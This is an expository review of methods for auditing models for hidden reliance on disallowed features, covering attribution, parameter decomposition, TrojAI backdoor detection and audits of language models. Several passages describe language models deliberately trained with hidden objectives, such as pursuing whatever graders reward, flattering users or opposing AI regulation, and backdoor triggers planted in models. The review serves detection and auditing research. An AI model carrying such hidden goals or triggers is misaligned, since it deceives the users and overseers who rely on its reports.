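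### Decomposing only part of a model

Vigouroux and Sharkey reduce the computation needed by decomposing only what a model uses on chosen inputs. (Sharkey also worked on the three methods above, so this is not an independent replication.) Their method trains small pieces for the chosen inputs and puts everything else in each weight matrix into one large remainder. It also runs ordinary text through the model, because otherwise nothing would constrain the pieces on inputs outside the chosen set, and removing them could have unpredictable side effects. Christensen and Smith's decomposition of GPT-2 small from two sentences is open to this criticism.

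On the toy network with 100 functions, the targeted method found exactly the three mechanisms it was meant to find. Vigouroux and Sharkey then used it to study how a 12-layer transformer completes two lines of code, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers usually end with "np" and "pd". Removing the relevant pieces erased these completions and hardly affected other text. Swapping the outputs of two pairs of pieces made the model complete each line with the other's abbreviation. The pieces had not been trained for such a swap, so its success is good evidence that they describe part of the real mechanism.

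Their most important warning for auditors is that the decomposition can miss redundant mechanisms. If a model has two mechanisms that can each produce the same output, the decomposition needs only one, and the penalty on importance encourages it to ignore the other.

The small network shows how this could hide a disallowed feature. Suppose the bank refuses any applicant with a risk score above 3. An applicant with a = 4 and d = −2 has a score of 8. Debt and age contribute 4 points each, so either alone is enough for a refusal. If the decomposition only has to reproduce the decision and keeps the debt component, it can remove any amount of the age component without changing the result. Age then counts as unneeded for this applicant. It would count as needed for someone with a = 1 and d = −2, whom the bank refuses only because of age. An audit is most likely to miss the use of age when the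 two mechanisms overlap for nearly everyone in the data.

Vigouroux and Sharkey confirmed the problem on a transformer they had trained to perform the same copying task in two layers, either of which was enough by itself. The decomposition missed many of the pieces involved. They also found preliminary signs of missing mechanisms when they decomposed what a language model uses to process CSS, the code that styles web pages. They note that the problem is also unsolved for full decompositions.

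### An outside comparison

The most critical test so far comes from Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), who have a competing method. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, they applied VPD to one weight matrix in each of three language models: GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B (roughly 2 billion parameters) and Qwen-3-8B (roughly 8 billion).

To test whether the pieces had recognizable meanings, they showed another language model four texts on which a piece was active and one taken from a different piece, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. They also removed the pieces that most affected a chosen feature inside the model, and calculated the ratio of how specific the effect was to how specific it was when they removed the same number of random pieces. A ratio of 1 means the effect was no more specific than with random pieces.

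| Model | Odd one out: VPD, competing method | Specificity of removal: VPD, competing method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37%, 68% | 0.9, 3.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20%, 62% | 0.5, 2.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22%, 57% | 0.9, 6.7 |

On the two larger models, VPD's pieces were no easier to recognize than chance would predict, and removing them had no more specific an effect than removing random ones. Cao and colleagues think this is partly because VPD relies on the model's final output, which is a weak training signal for a matrix deep inside a large model. Their method trains the pieces to reproduce the output of the matrix itself and ties each piece to a feature of the model's internal activity.

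These results give serious reason to doubt that VPD works at scale, but they aren't conclusive. Cao and colleagues had an interest in the outcome, tested only one matrix per model, and trained the VPD decompositions themselves. Less favourable settings for VPD could explain some of the gap. However, its recognition scores on the large models stayed near chance even when they counted a piece as active only above a higher importance threshold, which should have favoured VPD. Their own method also leaves out VPD's penalties for damage after removals. Its better scores show that its pieces are easier to interpret and edit, but they don't show that the model uses nothing outside a chosen set.

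### Disallowed features

None of these studies tested whether parameter decomposition can detect that a model relies on a disallowed feature. The pronoun example comes closest, but the researchers chose a sentence in which gender obviously mattered and then traced its effect. Nobody applied the method to a set of models, some that relied on such a feature and some that didn't, and counted how often it told them apart.

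The choice of data would matter in such a test. The hidden flag t from earlier is 0 for every applicant in the data, so the weight on t doesn't affect any of their outputs. The decomposition could therefore leave that weight in the remainder or in a piece that never counts as needed. The targeted method would have the same problem unless the auditor included examples with the flag on. An auditor who already had such examples could compare the outputs with and without the flag, and would need the decomposition only to find which weights produce the difference.

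## Tests on models with a planted dependence

Researchers have tested several methods other than parameter decomposition by planting a dependence in a model and seeing which methods find it.

### Planted words in text

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted shortcuts in three collections of text: short extracts from film reviews, full film reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They invented tokens that never occur in ordinary text, such as #0 and #1, and let them determine the label in one of three ways:

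- One token gives the label away: #0 means label 0 and #1 means label 1.
- The same tokens give the label away only if another special token is also in the text.
- Both tokens appear, and whichever comes first gives the label.

They added enough of these texts to make each training set 20 per cent larger. To check that the trained models used the tokens, they wrote new texts in which only the tokens determined the label. Models trained with the planted texts labelled at least 99.7 per cent of these correctly. Models trained on the original data got 50 per cent right, so nothing else in the texts indicated the label. On ordinary test data, the planted shortcut lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points on average, too little for an auditor to notice.

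Each attribution method then ranked the tokens in every text. Precision is the share of planted tokens that a method ranked at the top, which means first place for a single token and the first two places for a pair. The table gives the average precision over the nine combinations of text collection and shortcut. The LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a text one word at a time, and BERT is a transformer.

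| Method | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 61% | 98% |
| Mean of the gradient | 35% | 42% |
| Gradient times input | 82% | 44% |
| Integrated gradients, all-zero baseline | 88% | 44% |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder-token baseline | 84% | 65% |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 85% | 83% |

The first two rows use the same gradients but turn them into scores differently. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, so each token has a list of slopes, which the auditor has to reduce to one score. Positive and negative slopes can cancel when the auditor takes their mean, as they did for age in the small network, but not when the auditor measures their overall magnitude. On BERT, switching from the mean to the magnitude was enough to raise precision from 42 to 98 per cent.

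Integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline had the best results on the LSTM, but an auditor who chose it for that reason would have missed more than half of the planted tokens on BERT. LIME, which intervenes on text by blanking out random words, gave the most consistent results.

Methods that succeeded on the easiest shortcut didn't always succeed on the others. On the LSTM, gradient times input found every shortcut that used a single token, but its precision fell to 35 per cent on full film reviews when the label depended on two tokens together. Each figure comes from one trained model, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

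The test was easier because every text contained the shortcut and the shortcut determined the label perfectly. Bastings and colleagues also scored the methods only on models that used the tokens, so the results don't show how often a method would flag a token that the model ignores.

### Signals the auditor does not suspect

An auditor who doesn't suspect a shortcut may never look at an example that contains it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using classifiers for hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. During training, one class of images carried a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

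To measure reliance, they took images that the model had put in other classes, added the signal, and counted how many the model then put in the signal's class. They treated a model as relying on the signal if more than 85 per cent of the images switched to that class, and as normal if fewer than 10 per cent switched for every signal and class. They then compared the explanations for the two kinds of model.

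On images that contained the signal, the four gradient-based methods picked out the tag and the stripes but did less well on the blur. They could also highlight a signal in a normal model that didn't use it. On images without the signal, no method could conclusively separate the models that relied on it from the normal ones. Auditors would usually do worse than this comparison implies, because they have only one model and no normal version to compare it with.

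The explanation of an image without a tag may show nothing about what the model would do if the image had one, just as the hidden flag t in the lending example left no trace in the gradients while it was 0.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier. Some saw heat maps made from gradients, some saw influential training images, and some saw scores for how strongly the output depended on named concepts such as stripes. A control group saw only the predictions. When participants had no warning about possible spurious signals, none of the explanations helped them notice that the classifier relied on one. With a warning, only the concept scores helped, and only for visible signals.

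*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown signals, and it proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation on that task. The two positions are compatible, since an explanation can contain evidence of a problem that people looking at it don't recognize.

Backdoors also provide known answers to test against. A backdoor is a planted dependence that makes a model give a chosen output whenever a trigger is present. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) uses this control over the output to establish which part of an image an attribution method should highlight, and sets up the same conditions for different types of method. Such a test starts with a triggered image, so it measures how well a method locates the trigger, not whether an auditor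 with ordinary images would discover that one exists.

*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) uses attribution to choose which layer of a network to repair. The method takes an image with the trigger and a clean copy, then uses integrated gradients to estimate which layer is most responsible for the difference in output. A single clean copy can be enough for the repair, but this method, too, can only be used after someone has found the trigger.

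### Automated search for visual features

An auditor can look for an unsuspected feature by guessing many possibilities and testing each by intervention. Language models have made the guessing easier. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes SAIA, an agent that does this for image models. It examines the highest-scoring images, proposes an explanation, and generates or edits images to test it.

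When the agent reaches a conclusion, such as that the detector scores teddy bears higher in classrooms, a separate language model describes ten images that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten that should score low. An image generator makes the images and the detector scores them. If the two groups' scores don't differ enough, the agent revises its conclusion and tries again, up to ten times. Most runs stopped after two to four rounds.

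Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 object detectors with 18 kinds of known dependence, including colour, background, and the age or sex of the person in the picture. Each detector combines two existing models, one that finds the object and one that checks for the attribute. If the object appears without the attribute, a fixed rule lowers the score. Some detectors reversed familiar stereotypes, for example by giving aprons higher scores when men wore them.

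SAIA's explanations predicted the detectors' behaviour better than those of three baselines: a method that only summarizes the top-scoring images, an earlier agent called MAIA that experiments but does not test its own conclusions, and the best of ten MAIA runs. When another language model judged whose description was closer to the truth, it chose SAIA's in 59 to 62 per cent of the comparisons for strong dependences, a modest advantage over the 50 per cent that would be a tie. SAIA did somewhat worse on the reversed stereotypes, probably because the language model behind it is biased towards the usual ones.

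Ten more detectors each depended on two attributes. Five required both, for example that a bench be wooden and on a beach, and the other five required either one.

| Rule | SAIA found both | MAIA found both |
|---|---|---|
| Both attributes required | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Either attribute enough | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The either-or detectors are difficult for the same reason that redundant mechanisms are difficult for parameter decomposition. If a wooden bench is on a beach, changing the wood to metal leaves the score high, and so does moving the bench to a park. The score drops only when both attributes are missing. SAIA also tended to stop once it had found one explanation that worked.

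This benchmark can't test weight-based methods, because the dependence is in the rule that joins the two models, not in any trained weights. Every detector in the benchmark has a planted dependence, so it also doesn't show how often the agent would report one in a model that has none.

SAIA also found dependences in widely used models. YOLOv8, which detects objects for self-driving cars, recognized pedestrians more readily at crosswalks. On real photographs, its average score was 0.49 for pedestrians at crosswalks and 0.07 for pedestrians elsewhere. The effect was much weaker for CLIP, a model that matches images to text, whose average score for teachers was 0.25 in classrooms and 0.23 elsewhere. Photographs of pedestrians on and off crosswalks may also differ in other ways, such as how far away the people are, so these comparisons are less conclusive than comparing edited versions of a single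 image.

### Automated search for patterns in text

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searches for shortcuts in text classifiers. Ravuru and Srivastava applied it mainly to BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, both trained on pairs of sentences to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Earlier research had already established which shortcuts these two models learn from this data, so there is a fairly good known answer to check the results against, even though no shortcut was planted.

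A language model read training examples without their labels and proposed 625 patterns, such as "the two sentences share more than two words", each written as a short piece of code. After removing duplicates and faulty code, UNMASK kept the ten patterns that had the strongest statistical links to a label and held up on separate data.

A statistical link doesn't show that a model uses the pattern, so UNMASK then edits the pattern out of individual examples. One language model rewrites the sentences, code confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model checks that the correct answer hasn't changed. If the classifier's probability for the linked label reliably drops by more than a small threshold, UNMASK counts the pattern as used. Ravuru and Srivastava checked 100 of the accepted edits by hand and found that 94 had kept the correct answer.

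UNMASK confirmed nine of the ten patterns on BERT and six on RoBERTa, and the results were the same in all three training runs of each model. The patterns included word overlap and negation, as expected from earlier research. Removing the overlap of more than two words lowered the probability of "follows from" by about 15 percentage points.

The pattern with the strongest statistical link to a label, "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, failed on both models. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that a strong link in the data does not guarantee that a model uses it. That is true in general, but this pattern is weak evidence for it, because the average drop was still 7.4 points, close to the 7.9 for negation words, which passed. The pattern occurs in only 1 per cent of the contradictions, so there may have been too few examples to confirm the effect,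 and an auditor should not take the failure to mean that the models do not use the pattern.

As a control, they ran the procedure on classifiers that label film reviews as positive or negative. The statistical stage picked out words such as "superb" and "stupid", but editing them out hardly changed the predictions, and UNMASK confirmed none of the 13 patterns it could test. This shows that rewriting a text doesn't shift the output by itself. The classifiers may still rely on sentiment words, because the edits had to keep the review's opinion, so a rewrite could replace "superb" with another word of praise and leave the prediction unchanged.

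The most relevant result for auditors comes from classifiers trained to recognize toxic online comments. UNMASK found ten patterns, six of which mentioned religious, racial or sexual groups. In one run of BERT, editing out words for racial or ethnic groups lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by 48.5 percentage points. That figure is an upper limit on the pattern's effect, because the edits also removed other patterns in the same comment. The baseline, a list of the ten single words most strongly associated with the label, contained only insults.

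The comments' annotators recorded eight identity groups, and the ten patterns recovered all of them except male and female. An auditor relying on this search to check for sex discrimination would have had no pattern based on words for men or women to test. When the disallowed feature is known, it is safer to test it directly and use an automated search only for features nobody has thought of.

### Influence alone does not identify a disallowed feature

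Even a perfect measure of reliance won't distinguish proper dependences from improper ones. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *CADET* with planners, the part of a self-driving system that decides where the car should go. They generated 400 simple traffic scenes and wrote a mock planner that braked for vehicles and pedestrians in its way. They also planted two shortcuts, so that it braked whenever there was a mailbox and whenever there was a billboard in sunny weather.

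To measure influence, they removed each object in turn and recorded how much the planned route changed. These are the averages, scaled so that the most influential object in a scene scores 1:

| Object | Influence |
|---|---|
| Vehicle in or entering the car's path | 0.76 |
| Pedestrian | 0.74 |
| Mailbox | 0.84 |
| Billboard | 0.25 |
| Tree | 0.01 |

The method measured reliance well, giving very low scores to the trees, which the planner ignored, and high scores to the mailboxes. But it gave similarly high scores to vehicles, for which the planner should brake. When Guo and colleagues flagged the most influential objects as spurious, they caught 92 per cent of the planted dependences, but only 34 per cent of the flagged objects were spurious.

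CADET adds a physics rule that estimates from an object's position, speed and type whether it could affect the car. It then flags objects that strongly influence the plan but could not physically affect the car. Adding the rule raised the share of correct flags to 95 per cent, and CADET still caught 89 per cent of the planted dependences. The physics rule alone also flagged all the trees, so only 19 per cent of its flags were correct.

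| Method | Flags that were right | Planted dependences found |
|---|---|---|
| Influence only | 34% | 92% |
| Physics only | 19% | 91% |
| Influence that varies with weather or time of day | 11% | 20% |
| Influence and physics together | 95% | 89% |

The spurious objects in the benchmark are mostly off the road, which suits CADET because its physics rule checks for that. In lending, the bank's policy serves the same purpose as the physics rule. An attribution method can show that debt and age both affect the score, but only the policy makes one of them a problem. The auditor needs such a rule even with a perfect attribution method.

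Guo and colleagues also found a flaw in their planned test of a repair. The test would remove every object that the physics rule classed as irrelevant and check that the route stayed the same. A repair that had already removed those objects always got a perfect score, whether or not the planner had relied on them. Guo and colleagues therefore changed the test to add new irrelevant objects to the scenes.

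SparseDrive, a real planner, was then audited on 81 frames of recorded driving, where nobody knows what the planner actually relies on. Objects that could affect the car had on average 9.5 times the influence of those that could not. In some frames, though, the most influential irrelevant object shifted the route as much as a relevant one. Removing the flagged objects changed the standard measures of the planner's accuracy by less than 0.1 metres, so those measures would not have revealed the problem.

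### Trigger search and weight analysis in TrojAI

The largest test of weight-based detection is TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started in 2020. Its teams built detectors for hidden triggers, also called Trojans. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

For each round of the contest, the organisers trained a set of models, some with a hidden trigger. They gave the teams some of these models, labelled by whether they contained a trigger, and kept the rest on a government server. A detector received one model at a time and returned the probability that it contained a trigger. Teams could submit a new version about twice a day and gradually tune it to the test, so the organisers held back another set of models to check for overfitting.

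The organisers eventually made AUROC their main measure, which is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen model with a trigger above a randomly chosen clean one. They had first used a measure that heavily penalizes confident mistakes, but the early detectors' probabilities were poorly calibrated even when they fell on the right side of 0.5. An auditor who gets 0.9 from such a detector therefore should not assume a 90 per cent chance of a trigger.

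The teams mainly used two approaches. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistics in the weights and doesn't require running the model. Trigger search, which the programme calls trigger inversion, runs the model to look for a change to the input that sets off the hidden behaviour. For an image classifier, this might be a small patch that makes the model assign almost any picture to the same class.

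Trigger search was arguably the most successful approach in the contest, especially on larger models. Weight analysis was much faster and did best on small models when the teams had reference models for comparison. It was much less effective on large, complex models, where a trigger's effect on the weights is too small to stand out.

If trigger search returns a patch, the auditor can also test it by adding it to new images and seeing whether the output changes. A weight-based detector returns only a probability that the model has a planted dependence, so the auditor still doesn't know which feature of the input to change.

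The programme also found that models can develop triggers that nobody planted. A classifier might associate cows with grass, for example, so that a grassy background affects its answer. These triggers, which Reese and colleagues call natural Trojans, make it harder to tell an attacked model from a flawed one. An auditor looking for reliance on a disallowed feature may not need that distinction, because the model relies on the feature in both cases.

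### What weight-based detectors learn from

The connection weight score and Garson's score rate the inputs of one network. A TrojAI weight detector instead turns each model into a list of numbers. These may be simple statistics for each layer, such as the largest or average weight, or they may describe the patterns within a weight matrix or how sharply the model's error rises when the weights change. An ordinary classifier, such as a random forest, then learns from labelled models which lists tend to come from models with triggers.

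Other detectors use the weights themselves. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) tests a linear detector, which requires no knowledge of the trigger, on TrojAI models and on models from a separate 2022 competition. The detector multiplies each weight by a learned number, adds the results, and classifies the model by the total.

The arbitrary order of hidden units makes it difficult to compare models by their weights. In the small lending network, exchanging unit 1 with unit 5 would move several weights to new places in the list without changing the output. The linear method therefore sorts the weights before comparing models. Sorting does not undo the rescaling trick that could hide age in one version of Garson's score. Rescaling changes the sorted list and many simple statistics, so somebody who knew how a detector worked could use it to try to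 mislead the detector.

Detectors need reference models because a weight isn't suspicious by itself. If the largest weight in a model is 3, an auditor can't tell whether that is unusual without knowing the largest weights in similar clean models. The detector needs enough models with and without a trigger to learn which differences come with the trigger and which are ordinary variation between training runs.

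The task is much easier when the suspect model is a public model fine-tuned on new data, because the auditor can subtract the public model's weights and look only at what changed. Reese and colleagues found weight analysis well suited to this case, while trigger search did relatively better on models trained from scratch. In later rounds, the organisers gave the teams fewer reference models, sometimes only one clean model and one with a trigger, because real users rarely have a large collection.

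An early method avoids reference models by comparing the classes within a single model. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) examines the final layer, which has one row of weights for each class. In models with a trigger, the row for the trigger's target class tends to have a higher average weight than the others, so the method looks for a row with an unusually high average. It would not help with a lending model that has a single output, because there is no second row to compare.

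Detectors transferred poorly to unfamiliar kinds of model. A technique that worked on image classifiers often failed on language models, and the teams had to do a lot of new work for each domain. Triggers are also harder to find in a large network with a simple task, because they can be hidden among the many weights that the task doesn't need. The changes are easier to spot when the main task needs nearly all the weights.

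These results provide little evidence about whether weight analysis could detect that a bank's model uses age. The teams trained their detectors on models with planted triggers, and a dependence learned from ordinary lending data could affect the weights differently. An auditor with the bank's training code could train reference models with and without a dependence on age, but would then have to show that a detector trained on them works on other models.

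Large language models remain an unsolved problem for both approaches. There are far too many possible texts to search, and the trigger may be a topic or the context of a conversation instead of a particular phrase. Reese and colleagues consider the traditional detection methods obsolete for these models.

### Hidden objectives in language models

Some audits look for a hidden objective instead of a trigger. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to do whatever it believed the automated graders used in training would reward. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing this. The three teams with access to the weights and training data discovered the objective, using techniques that included searching the data, questioning the model and examining its internal activity. The fourth team could only prompt the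 model, and it failed. This suggests that greater access helps, though only one team lacked it. Because the other three had both the weights and the data, the contest can't show whether the weights alone would have been enough.

### Results by method

The figures below come from different tasks and measure different things, so they can't rank the methods against each other.

| Method family | Did the auditor know the feature? | Result | Test conditions |
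|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based: size of the gradient | Not named, but present in every text | 98% precision on BERT, 61% on the LSTM | Planted words that determine the label (Bastings and colleagues) |
| Gradient-based: gradient times input | Not named, but present in every text | 44% on BERT, 82% on the LSTM | Same |
| Intervention-based: LIME | Not named, but present in every text | 83% on BERT, 85% on the LSTM | Same |
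| Gradient-based: heat maps | Known | Found tags and stripes, weaker on blur, prone to false alarms | X-rays and dog photographs (Adebayo and colleagues) |
| Gradient-based: heat maps | Unknown | No conclusive detection | Same models, images without the signal |
| Intervention-based: SAIA | Unknown | Both attributes found in 4 of 5 models that required both, and 1 of 5 that accepted either | Rules added to existing image models (Li and colleagues) |
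| Intervention-based: UNMASK | Unknown | Confirmed 9 of 10 proposed patterns on BERT, 6 of 10 on RoBERTa | Shortcuts learned from ordinary data (Ravuru and Srivastava) |
| Intervention-based: removing objects | Unknown | Found 92%, but only 34% of flags were right | Mock driving planner (Guo and colleagues) |
| Removing objects, with a physics rule | Unknown, but the rule defines what is improper | Found 89%, and 95% of flags were right | Same |
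| Weight-based: classifiers trained on models | Unknown | Best on small models with references, much weaker on large ones | TrojAI contest (Reese and colleagues) |
| Intervention-based: trigger search | Unknown | Arguably the most successful in the contest | Same |
| Mixed methods, with weights and training data | Unknown | 3 of 3 teams succeeded | One language model with a hidden objective (Marks and colleagues) |
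| Prompts only | Unknown | 0 of 1 team succeeded | Same |

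## Running an audit and judging its result

None of these figures shows how often a method would be wrong about a particular bank's model. An auditor has to measure that as part of the audit, using similar models whose reliance on the feature is already known.

### Set the terms before seeing any scores

The auditor starts by listing the disallowed features and the columns that could act as proxies for them, because a list made later could be adjusted, even unintentionally, to suit the result. The bank also has to say which proxies it has good reason to use, which can be hard to judge. Fisher and colleagues counted prior convictions among the permitted inputs to COMPAS, but they acknowledge that convictions for minor offences can partly stand in for race, because arrest rates differ between groups. If the auditor reports the model's reliance on such columns separately, readers who disagree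 with the bank's judgement can still use the audit.

The next choice is which inputs matter. With a random sample of recent applicants, the result applies to the people who currently apply to the bank. Made-up profiles can cover groups that rarely apply now but might later, though some profiles will be implausible. The choice affects the result because models with similar predictions on one range of inputs can behave differently on another, as *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) points out.

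The auditor also needs to set the smallest effect that matters. For a bank that refuses applicants with a risk score above 3, this could be a shift of 0.2 points when an applicant's age changes by twenty years, or a changed decision for one applicant in 1,000. Score shifts are easier to detect, since a small shift rarely moves an applicant across the cutoff, but changed decisions measure the harm more directly. Even if the law forbids any use of age, the auditor still needs a threshold, because no finite test can rule out effects of every size.

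### Train control models

Control models are trained by the auditor with the bank's code and columns so that some use the disallowed feature and others don't. The auditor can produce both kinds by replacing the recorded outcomes with ones computed from a chosen rule, as described earlier for comparing weight-based scores. The controls that don't use age should still receive the age column, because a model without it can't be used to test whether a method raises false alarms about age.

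The auditor then edits applicants' ages to check which controls use age, and how strongly. In some controls, the effect of age should be no larger than the smallest effect that matters, because a method that finds an effect of 2|d| could easily miss one of 0.1|d|.

Controls can also be too easy. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes language models that answer clinical questions and have a planted gender or race bias. An AI agent audited 163 of these models. The more often a model put its bias into words, the more often the agent found the bias by questioning it, with a correlation of 0.79. An auditor who happened to train controls that often put their bias into words would overestimate how well the method works.

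*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that audit results depended on how the model was trained. It released 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. The auditing agent's best tool generated many varied prompts for the model to continue. With this tool, the agent identified the behaviour in 58 per cent of runs overall, but in 87 per cent on one group of models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The tool's advantage was much smaller on models that had learned from example conversations.

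It is also unclear whether success on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones, as *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes. The auditor should therefore make controls in several ways and plan around the lowest catch rate rather than the average.

Each training run counts as one observation, however many applicants the auditor scores with it. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) followed this rule when testing whether language models had seen benchmark questions during training. The study exposed small models from two families to the questions and trained each version ten times. In one family the effect was 2 percentage points and clearly above zero. In the other it was about 4 points, but it varied so much between runs that it could have been chance. A single run per family could not have shown this difference.

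### Measure each method's error rates on the controls

Before applying any method to the bank's model, the auditor runs it on the controls and counts how many of the models that rely on the feature it catches and how many of the others it wrongly flags. The auditor needs both rates to interpret a result. Suppose a method catches 90 per cent of relying models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others, and a regulator uses it on 1,000 models, 50 of which rely on the feature.

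| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the feature | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Does not rely on it | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 flags are right, or 32 per cent, because there are so many more clean models to flag by mistake. Of the 860 cleared models, 5 rely on the feature, or about 0.6 per cent. In general,

share of flags that are right = c × p / (c × p + w × (1 − p))

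where p is the share of models that rely on the feature, c is the catch rate and w is the rate of wrong flags. If half the models relied on the feature, 90 per cent of the flags would be right, but 10 per cent of the cleared models would rely on it. The auditor of a single bank rarely knows p, and so should report c and w and work out the conclusion for several plausible values of p.

A handful of controls is too few to estimate these rates precisely. If a method flags 2 of 20 clean controls, its estimated false-alarm rate is 10 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 32 per cent. In the example of 1,000 models, the share of flags that are correct could then be from 13 to 79 per cent, even if the catch rate were exactly 90 per cent. With 20 flags among 200 clean controls, that range would narrow to between 24 and 43 per cent.

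If an audit catches very few of the models that rely on a feature, a clean result is almost no evidence that a model doesn't rely on it. Opoku and Banahene used a strict rule for claiming that a model had an advantage from seeing the questions. The rule detected a planted advantage of ten percentage points in only 5 to 11 per cent of audits. Suppose a method catches 10 per cent of relying models and never raises a false alarm. It would clear 995 of the 1,000 models, including 45 that rely on the feature. Relying models would make up 4.5 per cent of those cleared, compared with 5 per cent of all the models before the audit.

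Their controls also showed that the test misses part of the effect of leaked questions. The test compares a model's accuracy on a question's published wording with its accuracy on a paraphrase. Training on leaked questions raised accuracy by 25 points on the leaked wording, but also by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen, so the comparison could detect only the remaining 6 points. Opoku and Banahene estimate that the test missed about three quarters of the effect, though the uncertainty is large. Editing an applicant's age can similarly miss a model's reliance on proxies for age.

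### Screen with cheap scores, then confirm by intervention

Screening is unnecessary when the disallowed feature is one known column, such as age. Running 3,000 applicants through a lending model at five ages each takes only 15,000 predictions. Screening is more useful when there are hundreds of columns, or when each edit takes a lot of compute, such as when a generative model has to redraw an image.

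The mean squared gradient and output-based permutation importance suit most screens. Scores computed from the weights can add a warning about a flag that is never on in the data. The auditor should use the controls to set a cutoff that misses few models that rely on the feature being audited, and accept the extra false alarms, because the next step removes most of them.

When two scores disagree, Sarpong and Commey recommend checking whether both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, then whether they use the same baseline and definition of a missing feature, and finally how much error comes from approximation. The disagreement is evidence about the methods only after these checks. An auditor who can intervene may not need to resolve the disagreement.

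To confirm a flag, the auditor uses matched pairs made from applicants not used in the screening. Suppose this step confirms 95 per cent of the flagged models that rely on the feature and wrongly confirms 1 per cent of those that don't. Of the 140 flagged models above, it would confirm about 43 that rely on the feature and about one that doesn't. The two steps together would still miss about 7 of the 50 models that rely on the feature, and confirmation can't recover any that the screen has cleared.

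If a model's output can vary between runs, the auditor should also submit some unedited inputs twice. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) reports that rerunning the same question changed whether a language model's answer was correct on 8 per cent of questions, even at a setting meant to remove randomness. If editing a name changed 10 per cent of such a model's decisions, most of those changes could be ordinary variation between runs.

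The number of inputs an audit needs depends on how rare an effect the auditor wants to find. If the feature acts on one input in 1,000, the chance that n random inputs all miss it is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent at about 3,000 inputs. If none of 3,000 matched pairs shows an effect, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the tested change affects no more than about one such input in 1,000.

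An auditor needs more than one affected input to describe the effect. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least ten, the auditor needs a sample of about 15,700. If the auditor suspects a particular branch or loan product, taking extra applicants from there can make the required sample much smaller.

### Search for features nobody listed

The agents and language models described earlier can propose features that the auditor didn't think of, but it is hard to know when to stop searching. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, where they looked for features of texts that predict people's preferences, such as whether reviewers accept a paper. They ran four discovery methods over repeated rounds and used the last round to estimate what they had missed.

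Their method is a form of capture-recapture, which biologists use to estimate the size of an animal population from how often they catch the same animals again. If 4 of the last 80 proposals are new, the chance that the next one is new is about 5 per cent. The value of the undiscovered features is then roughly

gain from the last round × 0.05 / 0.95

plus an allowance for rare exceptions. In an audit, the gain could be how much better the listed features predict the model's output. If the last round improved that by 2 percentage points, the missing features would add about 0.1 points.

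The estimate assumes that the search tends to find important features first. That may be reasonable for writing style or image backgrounds, but not for a hidden trigger, which can have a huge effect and never appear in the data. A low estimate therefore doesn't rule out a trigger.

Every proposed feature needs its own test on fresh inputs. If the auditor tests 200 irrelevant features, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, about ten will look important. Gyawali and colleagues limit such errors in feature selection with knockoffs, artificial columns that imitate the correlations among the real ones. They select a real column only if its score exceeds its knockoff's by a large enough margin. The network has to be trained with the knockoffs, so the method can help with control models but not with the bank's finished one.

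### When the auditor has less access

An auditor who can't train controls can often make them from the bank's own model, even with only query access. To make a clean control, the auditor replaces every applicant's age with the average before submitting the application, so the result can't depend on the age column. To make a control that relies on age, the auditor does the same and then adds a known effect, such as 0.2|d|, to the returned score. The auditor can then run the whole test on both versions as if they were ordinary models.

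These controls show that the test works on this model, with this data and this software. They can't show whether a weight-based method would work, because the added effect isn't in the weights. To test such a method, an auditor who has the weights can copy the network and add hidden units that use age.

Testing the same copy of the model matters because that copy may be broken. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026) audits whether later text influences language models' outputs. It inserts known faults into each model and checks that the audit finds them. Without this check, the paper would have reported three false clean results, because those models had loaded in a broken state and showed no signal of any kind. *SteerCheck* (2026) likewise treats a negative result as impossible to interpret until there is evidence that the test can be passed.

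The 56 models from Sheshadri and colleagues can serve as ready-made controls for audits of language models. They are better for estimating catch rates than false-alarm rates, because every one has a planted behaviour. The agent could also make ten guesses and succeeded if any was right, so wrong guesses carried no penalty.

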